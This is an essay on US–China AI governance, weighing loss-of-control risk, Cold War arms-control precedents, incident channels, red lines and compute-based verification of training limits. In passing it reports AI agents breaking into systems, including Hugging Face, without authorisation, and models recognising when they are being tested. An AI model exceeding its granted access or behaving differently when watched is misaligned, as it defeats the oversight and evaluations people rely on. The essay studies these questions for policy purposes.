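Many governments think present harms and access to AI matter more than whether a future system might escape control. Schwab and colleagues note that many of the governments they studied see getting a fair share of the benefits as the more pressing half of AI policy. They also cite research by Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji on how international AI governance has marginalised the priorities of the countries where most people live.

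People in countries that use AI models built abroad already face fraud, biased systems and AI tools that work badly in their languages. Their governments can address these problems but can do little about loss of control. Schwab and colleagues write that each "must govern models built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax". A summit text on loss of control can therefore look to these governments like a request to endorse the worries of the same people who are racing to build the technology.

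If the objection is right, texts led by developing countries should concentrate on access, jobs and inequality, and the Rio and Delhi texts do. But many of these governments have also signed warnings about severe risks, which suggests they do not dismiss them. Kenya and Nigeria, for example, adopted the Seoul ministers' statement. According to Schwab and colleagues, both are now drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. At the BRICS summit itself, President Ramaphosa of South Africa brought up systems that humans may struggle to control.

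The objection is a good reason to put access first in a declaration but a poor reason to leave out loss of control, since the Bletchley signatories covered both benefits and dangers.

### Doubt about the risk itself

The GCSP article lists extreme dangers from AI under the heading "The four risks nobody disputes".

People disagree about whether loss of control is a serious risk. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the case for doubt in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work and dangerous industries demand evidence before adopting it. They think nobody would give a system an important job until it had proved reliable in lesser ones, so a badly misaligned system would fail early, while the damage was still small.

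Narayanan and Kapoor think that ordinary safeguards, such as limits on what a system can access, can keep people in charge even if the alignment problem isn't solved. They regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They think policies built around it, such as restricting who may have powerful models, would concentrate power and make societies less resilient.

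The incidents of 2026 partly support both sides. OpenAI's agents got into systems that nobody had given them access to, which is a problem for an argument that relies on limiting access. But people regained control and nobody died, much as the doubters would expect. The doubters' weaker point is that a system proves itself in minor jobs first. This works only if the system behaves the same way when the stakes rise, and the UN's scientific panel has reported that leading models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested.

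Mild doubt about loss of control fits the record much better than outright disbelief, since governments that flatly disbelieved in it would have no reason to put it in their own guidance. A government that thinks the danger is real but unlikely, or many years away, might mention it in domestic guidance, fund some research and ask companies to watch for it, but would not make a concession in a negotiation to get it into a declaration. It could even adopt China's circuit breakers, which are the kind of ordinary safeguard that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

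## Which international agreements the record makes feasible

A government that sees loss of control as a real but remote risk may sign an agreement that requires few concessions, but it will refuse one that might keep it from leading in AI. On that basis, the United States and China could already turn some of the wording they agree on into binding commitments on nuclear use, incidents and misuse by third parties. They have no agreed wording from which to negotiate a limit on AI development.

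### Three conditions

A treaty between rivals is likely to last only if it meets three conditions. Each side must itself fear the harm the treaty is meant to prevent, since neither will make concessions as a favour. Each must be able to check whether the other is complying. And a government that complies while its rival cheats must still have time to respond before it loses the competition. The Center for American Progress similarly argues that cooperation on the pace of AI requires mutual self-interest, not trust.

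Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, connects the three conditions in an economic model of a pause. Put simply, cooperation can hold if

*M(w)* ≤ min(*G₁*, *G₂*)

Here *G₁* and *G₂* are what the two countries gain by cooperating, *w* is the time a country has to respond to cheating, and *M(w)* is the cost of enough monitoring to deter it. The countries need more monitoring when they have less time to respond. If they fear the harm more, they gain more by cooperating, which can justify more expensive monitoring.

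The model includes the financial cost of monitoring but not the risk of exposing secrets. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre complies with the rules may also learn how its owner trains models. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think arms control is rare for this reason.

### What earlier rivals agreed

The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow began as a small part of proposals for general and complete disarmament. Both governments submitted draft treaties in early 1962 that included rapid communication between their leaders, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Hot Line Agreement Entered Into Force*. They did not agree on disarmament, but after the Cuban missile crisis that October they agreed on the communications link by itself and signed in June 1963. PNND, a network of legislators who work on nuclear disarmament, calls the crisis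 the "final, compelling impetus". During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the Americans used the link to prevent misunderstandings about their fleet in the Mediterranean, according to a commentary published with the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963). Barack Obama used it in 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin against using hackers to interfere in the American election, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*.

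The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents came out of talks on limiting strategic weapons. FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, describes two working groups under the main delegations, one on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and one on improving the hotline. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) gives the possible causes of disaster as "technical malfunction or human failure, a misinterpreted incident or unauthorized action", which could equally describe AI. According to PNND, each government made three promises:

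- to maintain and improve the safeguards it considered necessary against accidental or unauthorised use
- to notify the other immediately of incidents that risked nuclear war
- to announce missile launches beyond its own territory in the other's direction

Neither side could inspect the other's safeguards, but each could detect an unannounced missile with its own early-warning system.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was meant to stop their warships and aircraft from harassing each other at close range. In May 1967, an American destroyer had collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement required crews to keep clear of the other side's formations, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review what had gone wrong. The agreement did not limit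 the size of either navy, and crews could usually see for themselves when the other side violated it.

All three agreements took effect on the day the two governments signed them, without a vote in the US Senate. A narrow AI agreement could probably do the same, but a treaty that limits AI development would need approval from two-thirds of the senators present.

The Biological Weapons Convention, also from 1972, was far more ambitious because its parties gave up an entire class of weapons, but they did not create an inspectorate. A government that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Russia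 admitted the programme only in 1992. Governments later negotiated over a verification protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001 because it expected inspections to expose commercial and defence secrets without reliably catching cheats. The convention has made biological weapons so illegitimate that no government now openly claims a right to them, but other governments could not rely on it to secure Soviet compliance.

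Joint declarations seem to have mattered little to most of these agreements. Draft texts, working groups and near-disasters led to the first three. Richard Nixon's unilateral decision in 1969 to give up American biological weapons probably mattered more to the biological convention than any joint statement did.

The clearest exception began in November 1985, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and had experts study the idea of centres for reducing nuclear risk. Their governments repeated those words in the preamble of the *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987). Unlike the 2024 promise in Lima, the 1985 declaration came with work for officials to do. These are all successful cases, so they can't show how often declarations lead to nothing further.

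### Six proposals against the conditions

The table applies the three conditions to six proposals for the United States and China. The entries are judgements, and the ones for misuse and testing are the most open to dispute.

| Proposal | Do both sides fear the harm? | Can each check compliance? | Does restraint leave the competition open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
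| Procedure for AI incidents | Yes, for incidents that cross borders | Partly, after the event | Yes |
| Measures against biological and cyber misuse | Yes | Partly, by testing released models | Mostly |
| Exchange of testing methods | Partly | Yes, for the methods themselves | Mostly |
| Red lines | It depends on the line | Poorly, for model behaviour | It depends on the line |
| Limit or pause on training | Not enough, on the record so far | Yes for large data centres, poorly for small ones | Only for a limited time |

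### A binding pledge on nuclear use

The Lima wording on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", quoted by Lonergan, could go into a binding agreement almost unchanged, though Trump and Xi have not repeated it in a joint text. This older, narrower wording is a better starting point than their reported understanding in Shenzhen. The Shenzhen understanding covers military decisions more widely, but Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work.

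Negotiators would have to settle whether "the decision" includes the software-generated warnings a president acts on, and whether to include the other nuclear powers, several of which voted against the UN's broader text.

No government will let a rival inspect its nuclear command software. The two sides could instead tell each other which steps require a person and how they test for faults, much as American scientists once told Soviet colleagues about locks against unauthorised use. The argument for a pledge is that each government already has its own reasons to keep it and loses nothing by making it public. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calls military AI the most tractable subject for the two countries because both want to avoid unintended escalation. The main objection is that a pledge to do what both would do anyway changes very little, but a public pledge could make it harder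 for a later leader or general to quietly hand the decision to a machine.

### A procedure for AI incidents

The US and China have agreed to a channel for serious AI incidents but have not published any rules for it. The US left chip export controls out of its September proposal for the channel (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). That was sensible, because a warning system that depends on settling the chip dispute would probably never start.

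*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* is the most developed plan for filling in the rules. In it, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing body to agree on definitions of risks and incidents, share information routinely, set up notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. Technical officials, industry and cybersecurity specialists would take part, while existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world.

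Their model is the US–China Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, which descends from the Incidents at Sea agreement. They argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful. But China suspended the talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The talks resumed only in 2024. An AI procedure could fail in the same way, during the kind of crisis the two governments created it for.

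Verification is also harder than it was in 1971. An early-warning system can detect a missile, but an AI agent that misbehaves inside a company's network may leave no sign that other countries can detect. Governments could begin by agreeing to warn each other when a model from one country has entered systems in the other. The victim would often discover such an intrusion eventually, so a government that kept quiet would risk being caught.

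The hotline's history is the best argument for this proposal, since a cheap link that nobody needed on most days was useful in two wars. The strongest argument against it is that each side still has reasons to keep its own failures quiet. Lonergan classes the present arrangement as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control because it restrains nobody and cannot be enforced. This makes it the easiest of the six for both governments to accept.

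### Biological and cyber misuse

Tsinghua CISS regards misuse by non-state groups as the "clearest opportunity for early cooperation" and suggests starting with cyber and biological risks. Both governments endorsed the Bletchley Declaration's concern about these two fields. Lonergan quotes the Chinese account of the September summit in Washington as saying that the countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". Nobody has yet made preventing misuse a duty for the companies that build the models.

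An agreement on AI and biological weapons would have a legal foundation. In 2004 the UN Security Council, with American, Chinese and Russian votes, required every state to prohibit non-state groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An AI agreement could also require developers to test whether their models give dangerous biological help before releasing them, and to put safeguards in place.

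Each government could check part of this without inspectors by querying the other country's public models or downloading its open ones. It could not check unreleased models this way, and users can strip the safeguards from an open model. But the incentive to cheat is much weaker than it was for the Soviet Union under the Biological Weapons Convention, because a government gains almost nothing by helping a foreign terrorist make a pathogen.

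Cyberattacks are harder to agree on than biology. Both governments conduct cyber operations themselves, and criminal groups are often hard to distinguish from groups that a state hires or tolerates. Strict rules could also burden China more, since open models are among its strongest AI exports. The two governments could therefore begin with an agreement on biology alone and leave cyber misuse to the incident channel.

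### Exchanging methods of testing

Bessent has said he expects the two countries to exchange testing methods (ChinaTechNews, 2026), but no joint text commits them to do so. China is outside the network of testing institutes and has no single equivalent, but Scholefield and colleagues cite research that found five Chinese institutions that together do similar work.

*MAD problem*, an article on cooperation between the two countries, discusses sharing methods but not results. In it, Elmgren, who also co-wrote the incident proposal, says that officials who read the same technical papers may react sensibly without coordinating. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University replies that data for monitoring safety is hard to separate from data that helps build better models. His objection is serious, because evaluators must learn how to get a model's best performance before they can say what it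 can do.

The science of evaluating AI systems is also immature. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that answers biology questions badly is probably safe in that respect, but one that answers them well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests controlled trials with non-experts, which might persuade officials who distrust an ordinary benchmark. An American and a Chinese laboratory could publish a common design for such trials without sharing secrets about their models. The design would not restrict either side, but later agreements that impose limits will need a measure of danger that both governments accept.

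### Red lines

Most calls for red lines, which are uses or behaviours that governments would forbid outright, come from scientists. In March 2024 Western and Chinese researchers met in Beijing under the International Dialogues on AI Safety and proposed five: no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers and regulators. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, quote the group's conclusion that "decisive action is required to avoid catastrophic global outcomes from AI". In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including leading scientists and former heads of state, called for an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. Governments have not opened negotiations on one, with a few weeks left before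 that deadline.

The ministers' statement at Seoul included two of the Beijing group's concerns, but China did not sign it. Agreement among researchers from rival countries can give negotiators wording to use, but it is weak evidence that the researchers' governments will accept that wording.

Governments can agree more easily to prohibit uses of AI than to prohibit behaviours of AI systems. A government can promise not to give launch authority to software, and the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids making biological weapons with or without AI. But a developer may break a ban on deception or self-replication by accident. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without being told to, and under a strict rule against autonomous cyberattacks the United States would have been accountable for the break-in. Supporters of such a rule can fairly say that a red line is meant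 to create this accountability. But a government that knows its companies can't guarantee compliance will either refuse to sign or insist on a vague text.

To verify a rule about how models behave, inspectors would need access to unreleased models, including those that companies use only in-house. Neither government has offered such access. The most realistic red lines for now are the ban on AI launch authority and a ban on helping non-state groups make biological weapons, which largely repeat the first and third proposals.

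### A limit or pause on training

Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional" treaty, under which governments would stop AI development only if it proved too dangerous. It would cover civilian and military models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Government safety institutes would examine each model during development, and accredited auditors would check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk of misuse or loss of control, the state would have to make sure the developer paused. Cloud providers would report their customers' usage, and inspectors, possibly from an international body, could visit data centres.

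The treaty would have to include the United States and China, which have not agreed on any wording about limits. The institutes that would make the crucial decisions also don't yet recognise findings from the rival bloc. If an American institute found a Chinese model too dangerous, Beijing would see the institute as acting for a competitor. The conditional design does help in one way, because a government that doubts the danger can sign expecting that the institutes will rarely call for a pause.

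Most such proposals rely on counting computing power, because chips are physical objects that few companies can make. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and divide verification into three tasks: keeping declared chips within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. (Barten also co-wrote the conditional treaty.) They think the first two are technically feasible. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, so inspectors would have few places to watch.

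Finding hidden chips is the weak point. A facility with the computing power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws roughly 10 megawatts, and its cooling plant is unusually large for a building of its size. One satellite-image classifier found every such facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips have no traceable owner. A government might be able to hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

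Better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, so any limit on chips has to fall over time, and violations become harder to find. Some researchers therefore want to restrict AI research as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how to check compliance with such rules and warns that studies of verification could also help people evade the rules.

### Why a pause could run out of time

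Gan's model shows a further problem. In his example the follower is six months behind the leader, and its progress comes from two sources:

progress = own research + *δ* × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term represents knowledge that spreads from the leader at rate *δ*. This knowledge provides 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first. If the leader stops, the follower has less to learn as the gap shrinks, so catching up takes twelve months instead of six. A leader can therefore pause alone for a limited time without losing its lead.

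If both countries pause, their capabilities stay fixed but they keep installing chips, so a government that later cheated could advance much faster than at the start. Two years into the pause, the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up. In the example, the cost of adequate monitoring exceeds the gains from cooperation once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, 18.9 months into the pause. Shared commitments on safety research would extend the agreement to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8 months. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement would not hold even at the start.

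Gan presents these figures as illustrations. They assume a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed, and no government has endorsed an estimate close to that. A government that thinks the risk is much smaller would gain less from a pause and pay for less monitoring. But the mechanism is plausible whatever the numbers, and it suggests that a long pause also needs a cap on new chips. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such a cap.

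The parties would also need a way to end the limit. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none that specified when its purpose would be complete. He recommends that the limit last for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for safe development. Parties could withdraw at four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. If governments have no technical means to stop each other, he expects them to comply mainly to protect their reputations, which is a weak safeguard if one of them believes it is about to win.

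The case for a limit is that no other proposal would stop a company from building a system nobody can control. Large training runs are visible, at least for now, and a limit would in principle make both the United States and China safer. But Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted by Lonergan), and China would have to agree to freeze an American lead that Finke puts at about seven months. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues wrote in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be "highly difficult". On the present record, a limit fails the third condition and may also fail the first.

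### Do states already have a duty to act?

Druzin and colleagues argue that governments are already obliged to regulate the risk of extinction from AI. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying action against irreversible harm. They regard it as a general principle of international law and combine it with the human right to life, which requires states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. They conclude that states have to act before anyone proves the danger, because experts cannot rule out extinction.

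If this is right, a government cannot excuse inaction by saying it never signed an AI treaty. But Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute exactly what the principle requires, and critics say it can justify blocking almost anything. The United States has long resisted treating it as binding law, and China has signed but never ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights, which protects the right to life. No court can make either government comply. The argument may still help campaigners and judges within countries, but rivals would have to negotiate what the duty requires and how to check compliance.

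### The Council of Europe convention

Governments have already written one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024. It aims to ensure that AI use is "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law" (Council of Europe, 2026). It covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each party can either apply the same obligations, as the EU and Norway have chosen to do, or take other suitable measures, as Ukraine has chosen to do. The treaty excludes national defence, and parties may exempt activities that protect national security.

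The convention had 21 signatories by June 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Israel and the EU, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database. It is not yet binding on anyone because it needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. Only the EU, which is not a member, has ratified it, on 15 May 2026.

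China, Russia, India and Brazil have not signed the convention. China could join only by invitation after it enters into force, and would then have to accept duties on democracy that fit badly with one-party rule. Druzin and colleagues add that the text does not specifically address existential risk. Even if every country ratified it, nuclear command, military AI and limits on training would be left to other agreements. The convention suits governments that already share a view of rights, so it does little to bring the blocs into agreement.

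### After an incident

Some people expect governments to do nothing until AI causes obvious harm and then to act quickly. The hotline supports this view, since the American and Soviet governments had discussed the idea for years and agreed to it eight months after the Cuban crisis. Chernobyl is an even closer parallel. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments, including both superpowers, had adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. Scholefield and colleagues accept that the public may respond only to concrete damage, and they want companies to report incidents so that the evidence builds up earlier.

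At Sverdlovsk, by contrast, a banned programme killed people, but the Soviet government lied about the cause. No confession came for thirteen years, and no inspection system followed. The cause of a serious AI incident could be just as unclear, and each government might blame the other's models or spies. An attack that demonstrates what AI can do might also persuade a government to build more of it. The incidents of July 2026 contributed to talks and a warning channel, but they did not lead to limits on development. If people lost control of a far more capable system, there might be no time to negotiate.

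The Cold War cases suggest that governments in a hurry adopt proposals that already exist. After a serious incident, Washington and Beijing could plausibly sign rules for the warning channel or a pledge on nuclear use within months. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) therefore want the two governments to make a habit of talking before an incident. A verified limit on training would take much longer, because inspectors cannot easily trace chips that companies sold years before anyone kept a register.
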